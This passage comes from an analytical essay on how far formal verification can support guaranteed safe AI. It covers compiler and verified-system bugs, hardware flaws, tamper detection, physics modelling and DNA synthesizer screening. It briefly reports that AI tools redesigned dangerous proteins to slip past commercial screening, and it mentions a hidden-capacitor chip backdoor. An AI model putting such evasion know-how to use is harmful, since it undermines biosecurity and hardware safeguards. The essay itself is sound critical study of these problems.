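Most verified source code still depends on a compiler that nobody has verified. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers from eleven development teams for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each end by printing a number computed from the program's variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, and if the compiled versions printed different numbers, at least one compiler was wrong. The hard part is generating programs that have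 only one correct result, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets the compiler choose how to handle another 52. Csmith has to avoid all of these or keep them from affecting the output.

The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a very widely used compiler, mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned "true". Turning off optimization is the usual precaution, but 23 of the bugs in GCC and its rival LLVM appeared even with optimization off.

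CompCert, one of the eleven compilers, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code does. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it produce wrong code without warning. All six were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified part. In one, the compiler treated −1 as a very large positive number and so got a comparison wrong.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One of the processor's instructions takes a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but the model set no limit. CompCert therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432, which was correct under the model but can't be encoded on the real processor. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the out-of-range number, as the developers had counted on it to do.

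All the other compilers had bugs in the middle part, which optimizes the code, but Yang and colleagues found none there in CompCert after about six years of processor time. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which tests with Csmith found no incorrect output. Csmith did not then generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the result doesn't cover those. It is still strong evidence that the proof worked, because the same tests found bugs in every other compiler. CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to include the conversions between number types that had gone wrong, partly in response to the bug reports.

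### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers at once and has to stay consistent when messages go missing or machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and running the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports.

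Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Verdi's server crashed when the operating system returned only part of a client's request, because the shim layer treated the result of a single call as the whole request. A client could also hide a second command inside the name of a stored item, which made the server return wrong values to later requests. The algorithms behind Chapar require a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. These bugs are all examples of the model gap within a computer network, with no physics involved.

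Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The program did so anyway, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behavior. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count it as a bug, because they interpreted the proved property differently. Under either interpretation, a programmer could have introduced a fault that made the same payment twice, and the program would still have passed verification.

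The other three were in the verification tools. IronFleet used a program called NuBuild to run the prover on each file and collect the results. If the prover crashed, NuBuild failed to detect the error message and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did fail to start, because its library files were incompatible. A developer could therefore have seen code reported as verified when the prover had not checked it.

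None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the study. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems do far more and have far more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample. But protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement, and verification seems to have prevented bugs in them. The faults were in the code at the boundaries, which typically came to a few hundred lines, few enough to test thoroughly. The researchers' test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

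Turning a specification into working code still introduces bugs. The 2026 article *finding bugs in raft implementations*, from the software testing company Antithesis, examines production implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, but these programs have no machine-checked proof that they follow it. The article attributes their bugs to assumptions programmers made while implementing the specification. It also says there would be vastly more bugs without a specification. That is a guess, though it doesn't obviously serve the company's interest in selling testing.

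The Lean fault of July 2026 did affect machine-checked work, and it is more troubling than the tool bugs of 2017. Fonseca and colleagues found all the critical tool bugs outside the part that reasons about proofs, whereas Lean's was in the proof-checking kernel, whose small size did not keep it out. (Tools that verify neural networks have a further weakness, rounding errors in their own arithmetic.)

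### Faults in processors and memory

All these proofs assume that the computer does what its manual says, but two families of hardware flaw have shown that mass-produced computers sometimes don't.

Rowhammer is a weakness of ordinary memory chips, which store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. A program that accesses the same rows very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to change. The problem gets worse as manufacturers pack the cells more tightly, and attackers have found ways around the remedies so far. The seL4 proof that one program cannot modify another's data assumes that memory keeps its contents, and Rowhammer makes that assumption false.

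The seL4 developers warned that their proofs do not apply if a cosmic ray changes a bit. Cosmic rays strike at random, so engineers can estimate how often they will do damage. But an attacker using Rowhammer flips bits on purpose, so engineers cannot estimate that risk from the failure rate in ordinary use.

The other family involves speculative execution. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts executing them before it can check the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces that change how long later operations take. In 2018 researchers disclosed that a program could use these timing differences to infer data it had no permission to read.

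This did not invalidate proofs of functional correctness, because programs still computed the right results. But it showed how much depends on the condition in seL4's confidentiality theorem that excludes timing. Rowhammer is worse because a flipped bit can undermine any of the kernel's guarantees. No one found a mistake in the proofs in either case. Because the assumptions were written down, engineers could tell which conclusions were now in doubt, which helps them decide what to repair.

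Chip manufacturers use formal verification, and Intel funded a good deal of academic research on it after a division fault in its Pentium processor in the 1990s. But they have mainly used it to check digital circuits, and Rowhammer comes from the physics underlying those circuits. Omohundro has suggested a formal model that includes the electromagnetic and material physics of the memory chip. Engineers might use it to identify every dangerous pattern of memory access and translate programs into equivalent ones that provably avoid those patterns. This would help against Rowhammer only because people already know about it. A flaw in AMD processors that became public in 2024 affected chips going back to 2006, so a model based on the manual would have been wrong for 18 years without the public knowing.

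Hardware can also invalidate a proof's guarantee without any attacker. Krentsel and colleagues mention a proof that stored data survives a crash. The proof may assume that the drive saves data permanently on command, but the actual drive may not. They add that true assumptions can become false. For example, an update to a graphics processor's driver can reduce the memory available to a program, which can then fail even though its code has not changed.

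### The Perseverance lander

Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show what proofs about code leave out. He says engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used PropCheck, a tool based on formal verification, to make sure that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The check did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Even perfect verification of the code would therefore leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

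His 20 per cent comes from *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* and combines two categories of failure, "Failure in Computer Programming" and "Failure of Software Program". At face value, removing both would lower the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent. But the figure is bound to be rough. If 25 of 50 missions failed, 20 per cent is five missions, and moving one of them to another category changes the result by four percentage points. The missions also go back to the 1960s, so the average is a poor guide to a lander of the 2020s.

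A bigger problem is that not every software failure is a bug that a code checker can find. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one ground program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton seconds. Most people would call this a software failure, but a check of the onboard code for internal bugs would have missed it. Good software can also save a mission from a hardware fault, and a tally of failures does not count those rescues. The 20 per cent is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much risk verification can remove, and it could be too high or too low.

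Dickson's argument doesn't depend on an exact figure, because landing safely on Mars clearly takes much more than correct code. The example is weaker evidence against guaranteed safe AI, whose designs would include a model of the descent as well as the software. PropCheck was never meant to verify the landing, so it did not fail at that task.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Suppose every layer has a proof, and a laboratory buys a DNA synthesizer that comes with a proof that machines of its design cannot make certain viruses. The buyer can check the proof on a laptop, but that doesn't establish that the machine matches the design. It may have a manufacturing defect, or someone may have altered it.

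Dickson's fifth limitation follows from this. To be sure about the synthesizer, an inspector would need its full design and would have to take it apart down to the smallest components, and giving inspectors that much access creates its own security risks. Users of an internet chatbot have nothing to take apart, and Dickson thinks they cannot know whether the system they are using is the one in the proof. He therefore calls for continuous inspection, which he thinks AI companies are unlikely to accept.

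Inspection works well against accidental defects. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one synthesizer in 1,000 has a dangerous defect, and that inspectors catch 99 per cent of such defects and never reject a good machine. A machine that passes then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being defective. This calculation does not hold for sabotage, because a saboteur will pick a change that the inspectors are likely to miss. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. Ordinary tests would probably never trigger it.

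Taking machines apart also makes them unusable, so inspectors can only do it to a sample. If they dismantle 300 machines from a large batch and find no alterations, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent have been altered, because if 1 per cent had been, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But they can't rule out a single altered machine in the rest of the batch, and a saboteur may need only one.

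Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the inspection into the hardware. A sensitive device would contain sensors for conditions such as temperature, pressure, acceleration and magnetic fields, and would follow an exact rule for when to warn the rest of its network and when to erase its secret cryptographic keys. Laboratory equipment might also destroy dangerous biological material if someone broke in. Manufacturers would protect the production process, track each chip after it left the factory, and design chips so that a scan would reveal dangerous changes.

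Erasing the keys stops an altered device from passing as an intact one, though it does not prevent tampering. Secret keys can also partly solve the problem for remote services. A chip can hold a secret key that never leaves it, compute a short digital fingerprint of the program it is running, and sign the fingerprint with the key. A distant user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program in the proof. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the service is running the proved program, provided that the key is still secret, the chip computed the fingerprint correctly and the answers really come from that program. Apple and Intel already sell processors with protected areas that could support this. So Dickson's claim about remote services is too strong, although the user now has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

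Much of the plan is still unsolved, and it lists formal models of tamper detection among the open problems. The ideal is a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack. A more realistic aim, also stated in the plan, is a design that is provably safe against specified levels of attack. That guarantee would depend partly on the attacker's tools. The plan also acknowledges that self-destruction gives an attacker a new way to disable equipment. The sensors are hardware too, so somebody also has to know that they match their description. Comparing several sensors helps if one of them breaks, but much less if someone at the factory has altered them all.

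ARIA's programme, which aims to have AI systems produce proofs on a very large scale, treats the link between proof and machine as an open problem. Ammann writes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it "actually pertains to the system in question". A regulator who receives a manufacturer's safety case is in this position. Ammann thinks existing work on confidential computing and supply-chain security will help, but that adapting it requires further research. She therefore concedes the central part of Dickson's fifth limitation, that the link needs evidence beyond the proof itself, but not that this evidence must come from continuous physical inspection.

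Crash tests have the same problem as proofs, because they are informative only about cars that resemble the one tested. Manufacturers deal with this through quality control and periodic checks, without dismantling every car. The same methods should be enough for a machine running proved software if the only threats are wear and accident. They are not enough if a government or a criminal group wants to alter the machine, and no one has yet built a provable version of the tamper-sensing hardware that might protect it. Even with such hardware, a signed fingerprint would cover only the software. Someone would still have to inspect a drone's propeller, for example, because a crack in it doesn't change the fingerprint.

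## Whether physics and chemistry supply complete rules to prove from

A chain of proofs about a machine stops at its physical parts, such as brake pads, propellers or the molecules in a test tube. If physics supplied exact rules for these parts, a proof could deduce from the laws of nature how well a tyre grips or when a propeller will crack. Andrew Dickson argued in his 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like "complete symbolic rule sets". Steve Omohundro replied in the comments that people do have "a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws of physics".

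Both could be right, because "complete" can mean at least four things here:

1. People know the fundamental laws that govern everyday matter.
2. The laws of chemistry, materials and fluids follow from those fundamental laws.
3. People can compute what the laws imply for a particular object.
4. The rules that engineers use in practice have known limits of error.

Omohundro's reply mostly concerns knowing the fundamental laws, whereas Dickson seems more worried about computing their consequences. A safety proof for a car could do without both the laws and those computations if engineers' rules had known limits of error, because it needs only a reliable lower limit on braking from physics.

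### The laws behind everyday life

Omohundro relies on a 2021 paper by the physicist Sean Carroll, *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. Carroll combines the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every force except gravity, with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, for cases where gravity is fairly weak. He argues that this combination, the "Core Theory", underlies everything in ordinary human experience.

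He argues that an unknown particle could affect everyday objects only by interacting with the electrons, protons and neutrons in them. In quantum field theory, a particle that can bounce off an electron can also be produced when an electron collides with its antiparticle, and the rates of the two processes are related. Physicists have studied such collisions for decades, so any particle they have missed must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to noticeably affect everyday objects. An unknown long-range force between ordinary objects would have to be weaker than gravity, or laboratory measurements would have revealed it.

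Carroll claims only that "one particular level in one limited regime is now understood", not that physics is nearly finished. Omohundro describes the regime as energies below 10¹¹ electronvolts (about ten billion times the energy of a chemical bond), far from black holes, neutron stars and the early universe.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, offered to bet against Carroll at high odds. He expected at least one common experience to depend on physics that nobody yet understands, such as how general relativity and quantum theory fit together. *Quantum Gravity at Low Energies* (2021) summarizes the usual view that, outside a few exotic settings, every known phenomenon fits one theory or the other. The two can also be combined by treating gravity as an ordinary quantum field theory at energy densities far below the Planck scale, as Carney (2025) does in *Lectures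 on low-energy quantum gravity and its experimental tests*. This method is expected to break down at the Planck scale. Experimenters have not yet confirmed that nature works this way, but it could hardly matter for a machine, because the electric repulsion between two protons is about 10³⁶ times as strong as their gravitational attraction.

Habryka also pointed out that cosmic rays exceed Omohundro's energy limit. Omohundro answered that most carry only 10⁶ to 10⁹ electronvolts and that an adversary would find the powerful ones extremely difficult to produce. But roughly one particle above 10¹¹ electronvolts hits each square metre of the upper atmosphere every second, so a proof that assumed no such energies occur near the Earth would have a false premise. The practical effect is probably negligible. Physicists have studied collisions at 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts in the Large Hadron Collider,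 and engineers can measure directly how often cosmic rays disturb a chip.

Habryka had a better objection to Omohundro's claim that any failure of the Core Theory in its regime would be front-page news. Omohundro had cited the excitement when measurements of the proton's radius differed by about 4 per cent. Habryka replied that physicists notice a discrepancy only where they can calculate a prediction. Nobody knows what the Standard Model predicts about turbulence or a manufacturing process, so a conflict there could pass unnoticed. This is true, but Carroll's argument doesn't depend on checking turbulence, because any new effect in a large object would have to act through its particles, which physicists have tested very precisely. As an example, Habryka said that errors in Newton's theory of gravity resembled noise until relativity explained them, but Urbain Le Verrier had reported an unexplained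 drift in Mercury's orbit in 1859, more than 50 years before Einstein accounted for it.

Omohundro's word "formal" is harder to defend than "complete". A proof assistant needs axioms, and mathematicians have no accepted set of axioms that defines the whole Standard Model. Physicists get predictions from it using methods that work extremely well but lack a full mathematical justification. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a rigorous construction of the kind of theory that describes the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together.

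Chemistry has more complete rules than physics as a whole, because it mostly involves only nuclei and electrons that attract and repel each other electrically. Tosio Kato proved in 1951 that the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, determines how the state of such a system changes for all time. Apart from relativistic corrections, which matter mainly for heavy atoms, chemists therefore have exact rules from which a proof could start.

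### Why water freezes

Knowing the rules that atoms follow is different from deriving how a glass of water behaves. Habryka and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, argued about this in the comments, using the freezing point of water as an example.

Byrnes held that physicists understand each step from the Standard Model to the tools engineers use. At every step they leave something out, but they know what it is and why it doesn't matter, and they can do a more accurate calculation if they want to check. For water, the steps run roughly as follows:

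- The weak force causes certain kinds of radioactive decay, and gravity between molecules is minute, so physicists can ignore both.
- Quarks and gluons make up protons and neutrons. Supercomputers can calculate the proton's mass from the Standard Model fairly well, but they can handle only about two protons or neutrons together, and an oxygen nucleus has 16. Physicists therefore switch to an approximate theory of nuclei.
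- That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, which quantum electrodynamics describes. Two very different ways of measuring the constant that sets the strength of the electric force agree to about one part in 10⁸.

Byrnes concluded that an imaginary computer of unlimited power, given only the Standard Model, would calculate the right freezing point.

Habryka replied that physicists make different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often choose them with the help of measurements at the higher level. He thought that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict details such as Ice VII, a form of ice that appears under high pressure. He also said that engineers overbuild most things to suppress effects they have no good theory for, and that the need for measurements at several levels would be "the death of anything like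 formal verification".

Byrnes and Habryka disagreed less than it seemed. Byrnes wrote that he probably agreed with Habryka about formal verification and was defending only the narrow claim about the imaginary computer. He claims that higher-level laws follow from the fundamental ones, while Habryka mainly claims that nobody can work out the consequences without looking at the answer.

Attempts to calculate the melting point of ice support both of them. The methods start from electrons and nuclei, and nobody adjusts them to fit water. In 2009 Soohaeng Yoo, Xiao Cheng Zeng and Sotiris Xantheas used a popular approximation called PBE and got about 417 K, or 144 °C. In 2021 Pablo Piaggi and colleagues used a newer one, SCAN, and got about 312 K, or 39 °C. The improvement suggests that Byrnes is right about where the calculations are heading. But without measuring the melting point, anyone who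 had only the 2009 figure could not have known that it was 144 degrees too high.

Byrnes's procedure of checking with a more accurate calculation also has a known exception. 4gravitons' *Why Quantum Gravity Is Controversial* (2024) explains that physicists can often relax their simplifying assumptions one by one and get closer to the full theory, a process called perturbation theory. Some features of a theory, however, never appear in any of these approximations. Superconductivity, in which some cold metals lose all electrical resistance, is a good example. In the standard theory, its strength is proportional to

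e^(−1/g),

where g measures how strongly electrons in the metal attract one another. If g is 0.25, this is about 0.018. But a physicist who expands the expression in powers of g, starting from no attraction, finds that every term is exactly zero. The hundredth correction gives the same wrong answer as the first, so the extra work only adds false confidence.

Experimenters discovered superconductivity in 1911. Theorists had the Schrödinger equation from 1926 but did not explain the effect until 1957. The explanation needed no new fundamental laws, as Byrnes would expect, but probably no one would have looked for it without the experiments.

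A formal proof would also need each step to be a theorem, which is a much stricter standard than physicists usually require. In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma announced a derivation of the equations of fluid flow from Newton's laws, 125 years after David Hilbert had asked for work of this kind. Their derivation treats the fluid as an extremely dilute gas of tiny hard balls, which does not describe water. In the guaranteed safe AI designs, the highest grade of world model is one proved consistent with the basic laws of physics, and that proof would need derivations like this for every material in the machine.

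### Three hundred particles

Even if all the derivations existed, someone would still have to compute what they imply for a particular object, and the exact calculation grows very quickly with the number of particles.

Quantum mechanics describes a particle with two possible states, "up" and "down", by two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each state. Two such particles need four amplitudes, because the pair can be up-up, up-down, down-up or down-down. Each further particle doubles the number, so the exact state of n particles takes 2ⁿ amplitudes. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 particles need about 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good desktop computer, and 50 need about 18 million gigabytes. For 300 particles the number of amplitudes is

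2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰,

far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Thirty molecules of water contain 300 electrons, and each electron has many more than two possible states.

This doesn't rule out every proof about large systems. Omohundro pointed out that simulating a system is only one way to learn about it. His example is a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, which obeys the equation m·x″ = −k·x, where x is the weight's distance from its resting position, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The total energy is

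E = ½m(x′)² + ½kx².

E changes at the rate x′(m·x″ + kx), which is zero by the equation. E is therefore constant, and since neither of its terms can be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). This limit holds for all time, and proving it doesn't require calculating where the weight is at any moment. The limit still holds if there is an unknown amount of friction, because friction only takes energy away.

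Such shortcuts exist for many machines because engineers can design a machine to have them. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on this, since they want people to build provably safe systems rather than verify existing ones. Nobody designed viruses or the weather to be easy to verify, and in chaotic systems small errors also grow quickly.

For molecules and solids, the usual alternative to the exact calculation is density functional theory. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the lowest possible energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. The density takes far fewer numbers to describe than the full quantum state. On a grid with 100 points in each direction, it takes 100³, or a million. The full quantum state of the ten electrons in one water molecule has three coordinates for each electron, so it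 would take 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰.

In practice, physicists split the energy into four parts:

E = T + V + U + X.

T is the energy of motion that the electrons would have if they did not interact but had the same density. V is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the energy of repulsion within the overall cloud of electron charge. Computers can calculate these three accurately. X is the rest of the energy, including the effect of electrons' tendency to stay apart. The theorem guarantees that an exact formula for X exists, but nobody has a usable one. The simplest approximation treats each point in space as if it lay inside a uniform gas of electrons with the density found there. PBE and SCAN, the methods used for the two melting points, are more elaborate approximations to X.

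The best-known error of the common approximations is in the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron in a solid so that it can carry current. The gap largely determines whether a material conducts, so it is important for computer chips. Silicon's gap is about 1.1 electronvolts, but the simplest approximation gives about 0.6. For germanium, the same approximation gives almost no gap, which would make this semiconductor a metal.

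Byrnes took this error as a sign of the field's honesty, because everyone had known for decades that the calculated gaps were too small, and people were evidently not adjusting their methods to get the right answers. This is a good reply to the suspicion that such calculations are disguised curve-fitting, but a proof needs a guaranteed limit. If someone proved that the calculated gap can never exceed the true one, a designer could rely on it as a lower limit, for instance to show that an insulating layer in a chip will not conduct. Past results show only that the calculated gap is usually too small, so it could still exceed the true gap in the next material.

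In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, said that proving a DNA sequence is safe would take quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. His point applies to proofs that start from atoms and cover every way a sequence might cause harm, but not to a proof that a synthesizer refuses a fixed list of sequences.

### An undecidable question about matter

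In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf published a proof that a basic question about quantum materials is undecidable, meaning that no computer program can answer it correctly in every case. The question is whether a material has a spectral gap, which is a gap between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Roughly speaking, only a material without a gap can absorb arbitrarily small amounts of energy. The proof might seem to rule out complete rules for physics and chemistry.

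The materials are infinite flat grids of particles, each interacting only with its neighbours. The interactions are designed so that the lowest-energy state encodes a computer program running step by step, and whether the material has a gap depends on whether that program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs. So for any consistent set of axioms, there is a material in the family whose gap the axioms neither prove nor refute.

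This shows that knowing all the fundamental laws would not let anyone answer every question by deduction. It matters little for a particular machine, because real materials are finite. Finding the energies of a finite grid is a finite, though enormous, matrix problem, which a program can solve to any desired accuracy given enough time and memory. The obstacle for a real chip is therefore the 2ⁿ from the previous calculation rather than undecidability. Undecidability also means only that no single method works for every case, while a designer needs an answer for just one case and can choose it partly because it is easy to prove things about.

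In such a material, small samples can behave one way up to some size and larger samples another way, and no general method can predict the size at which the behaviour changes. Anyone who simulates a few dozen atoms and extrapolates to a whole component is assuming that no such change occurs. Cubitt and colleagues needed very artificial interactions to produce one, so the assumption is probably safe for ordinary steel or silicon.

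### Fitted rules and safety margins

Engineers rarely start from atoms. To find out when a metal part will break after repeated loading, which is called fatigue, they load many samples until they break and fit a curve to the results. A common form of the rule is

N = C/Sᵐ,

where S is the size of the repeated stress, N is the number of cycles until failure, and C and m are constants fitted to the tests. For welded steel, m is about 3. If a joint lasts 2 million cycles at one level of stress, the rule gives 16 million at half that stress. A load 10 per cent heavier than planned shortens the joint's life by about a quarter.

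One sample can last several times as long as another that looks identical, so design codes don't use the average. Eurocode 3, the European standard for steel structures, sets its curves low enough that about 95 per cent of samples should last longer, and designers then add safety factors. This working rule does have a known limit of error, but the limit is statistical and applies only to the types of joint and load that people have tested.

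The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how such a rule can go wrong. Its maker, de Havilland, tested a cabin section, which withstood more than 15,000 pressure cycles before failing. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 flights. Investigators concluded that the test was misleading because de Havilland had previously subjected the same section to a much higher pressure, which stretched the metal slightly at the points of greatest stress and made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service. A formal proof based on the test result would have been valid but would not have prevented the breakups.

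In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, posted on 28 August 2024, Omohundro (2024) announced a document explaining how fundamental physics and experimental data combine to produce engineering models. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig welcomed the plan but raised the old objection that a proof covers only a model. He also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or large one-off events, and suggested reasoning from the worst case instead.

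Heitzig's suggestion shows the limits of the fatigue rule. Knowing that 95 per cent of samples last longer is useful to someone who owns a thousand bridges and inspects them regularly. It is much less useful against an adversary, who might find a way to vibrate one bridge at a frequency nobody tested. A designer can protect against this by assuming the worst strength and load that seem possible, but people have to choose those figures by judgement and experiment.

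Omohundro's more practical proposal is to write existing design rules in formal language and have a program prove that a given design obeys them. This doesn't require deriving anything from quantum theory. For a bridge, the program could confirm that the calculated stress at every weld stays below the permitted value, and it would catch a missed weld or an arithmetic error. It would not have caught the fault in the Comet, because that fault was in the data behind the rule.

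### Physics in a proof assistant

Several groups have put parts of physics and chemistry into proof assistants. Omohundro cited one of them, a team of chemical engineers led by Tyler Josephson. In *Formalizing Chemical Physics Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2024), the team used Lean to verify the derivations of two theories of adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to a surface, as well as some of the gas laws and the equations of motion under constant acceleration.

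The simpler adsorption theory, which Irving Langmuir published in 1918, takes only a few lines. Let θ be the fraction of places on the surface that hold a molecule, and P the pressure of the gas. Molecules land on empty places at the rate aP(1 − θ) and leave at the rate dθ, where a and d are constants. When the two rates balance,

θ = KP/(1 + KP), where K = a/d.

The Langmuir formula gives the fraction of sites on a surface that gas molecules occupy at a given pressure. If its constant K is 1 per unit of pressure, half the sites are full at a pressure of 1 and three quarters at a pressure of 3. Lean can confirm that this follows from the premises: all sites are alike, each holds at most one molecule, and the molecules do not affect one another. The first premise is false for the charcoal that gas masks use to trap poisons, because its surface is irregular, so a chemist has to measure how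 far off the formula is.

Writing the proofs was still worthwhile because Lean required the team to state mathematical conditions that the original papers had left out. Someone who wants to use the formula in a safety argument can then see all of its assumptions.

Other work covers more fundamental physics. In 2014 Mike Stannett and István Németi used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to verify that no observer in steady motion can travel faster than light, given a few axioms of special relativity. Joseph Tooby-Smith began a Lean library for particle physics in 2024, which has since become PhysLean, a broader community project. It includes the quantum version of the weight on a spring, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles their mass, and a theorem that physicists routinely use in calculations with quantum fields. Most of this is textbook theory, and it is still far from a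 formal derivation of how steel cracks.

AI systems that write Lean proofs will probably make such libraries grow much faster. Omohundro expects these systems eventually to put the whole of science and engineering into formal language. That would make theories easier to combine and their assumptions easier to find, but putting a theory into Lean does not test it against observation. A proof assistant would accept a correct derivation of Mercury's orbit from Newton's laws, although astronomers have observed that the real orbit drifts from it by about 43 arcseconds a century.

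## Whether biology and human behaviour can be modelled well enough for proof

Living things are harder to reduce to rules than planets or gas molecules. The usual example in this debate is a DNA synthesizer, a machine that builds DNA to order. A proof could establish that the synthesizer never produces a sequence on a given list, or that it never produces anything harmful. Engineers can prove that software meets the first specification because it concerns only strings of letters, but the second requires a model of the organisms that the DNA might affect.

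### What a list can cover

A strand of DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Let L be a finite list of forbidden strings. The list specification requires that no member of L occurs in any string the machine accepts for synthesis. A program can check each position in an order in turn and reject the order if any member of L begins there. The proof needs only the invariant that, after the program has checked the first i positions without a match, no member of L begins at any of them. There are 4²⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, strings of 200 letters, so nobody could test them all, but the proof covers every one and requires no biology.

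The theorem is about the order, however, and the chemistry sometimes adds a wrong letter. If this happened once in 1,000 letters (a made-up figure), a 300-letter strand would be exactly right only 74 per cent of the time. Random errors are extremely unlikely to produce something on the list, but that is an estimate about chemistry and not part of the proof.

Dickson's argument is about the harm specification. He writes that a sequence can do damage in many ways, and that even for a virus, predicting its effect precisely would require simulating the virus and a human body together over a number of years. A commenter on his essay objected that nobody had proposed this, and that the actual proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens.

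The objection is only half right, because the proposals include both specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) offers the narrow synthesizer as an easier goal, but its system for bounding the risk of any given sequence needs the kind of model that Dickson thinks is far out of reach. Tegmark and Omohundro's demand that design software produce only what is provably safe for humans also requires such a model.

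Omohundro has since described a narrower plan in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2025 post by Nora Ammann. He wrote that he and Tegmark had assumed a list of permitted sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and a machine that rejects everything else. The plan is sensible, and a proof could support it. But he and Tegmark promised a good deal more in their original sentence about design software, so Dickson seems to have read them fairly.

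A list of forbidden sequences leaves out anything that nobody has recognized as dangerous, as well as close variants of the sequences on it. Screening programs therefore check for resemblance, and someone has to decide how close a match must be before it is flagged. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known dangerous proteins on a computer so that commercial screening programs missed many of them. After the suppliers updated them, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work, which is a useful improvement but does not prove that screening will catch every dangerous sequence.

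A list of permitted sequences avoids this problem because the machine rejects any sequence not on the list. This also blocks most new research until the board approves it, and the board has to use experiment and judgement to decide what is harmful. Neither kind of list covers machines without such a control, or what people do with the DNA after it leaves the machine.

### A cell with 493 genes

To show how far biology is from the harm specification, Dickson cites a 2022 simulation from the University of Illinois, which he describes as covering a two-billion-atom cell for 20 minutes. The cell was JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome researchers had cut down to 493 genes. It is about 400 nanometres across and, at roughly 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, contains a few billion atoms, so Dickson's figure is reasonable. But the simulation didn't track individual atoms. It divided the cell into tiny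 cubes and tracked whole molecules, such as proteins and RNA, as they moved between cubes and reacted at random. It used ordinary rate equations for metabolism. This three-dimensional version covered the 20 minutes Dickson cites. The team also simulated an entire cell cycle with a simpler version that ignored where molecules were.

Much of the model came from measurements of the cell it was meant to describe. Electron microscope images supplied the cell's shape and the positions of its ribosomes, which make proteins. Measured protein counts set the starting amounts, and many of the reaction rates came from experiments on other bacteria. The model gave about the right doubling time and realistic lifetimes for RNA molecules. These results show only that it matches typical behaviour under one set of laboratory conditions.

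By 2026 the same group had simulated the complete cell cycle of about 100 minutes in three dimensions, including chromosome copying and cell division. They used microscope images to constrain how the cell grew. Because many events in the model are random, every run produced a different cell.

Simulated time had therefore grown about fivefold in four years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes, so simulating a body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times the computing power of the 2022 simulation, or 60 doublings. Human cells are also much larger, which would raise that figure further. Dickson's conclusion that nobody will do this soon looks right.

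### Rates that do not travel

Computing power may not be the worst of it, since a faster computer would still need the right numbers to start from. A common formula for the speed of an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, is

v = Vs/(K + s),

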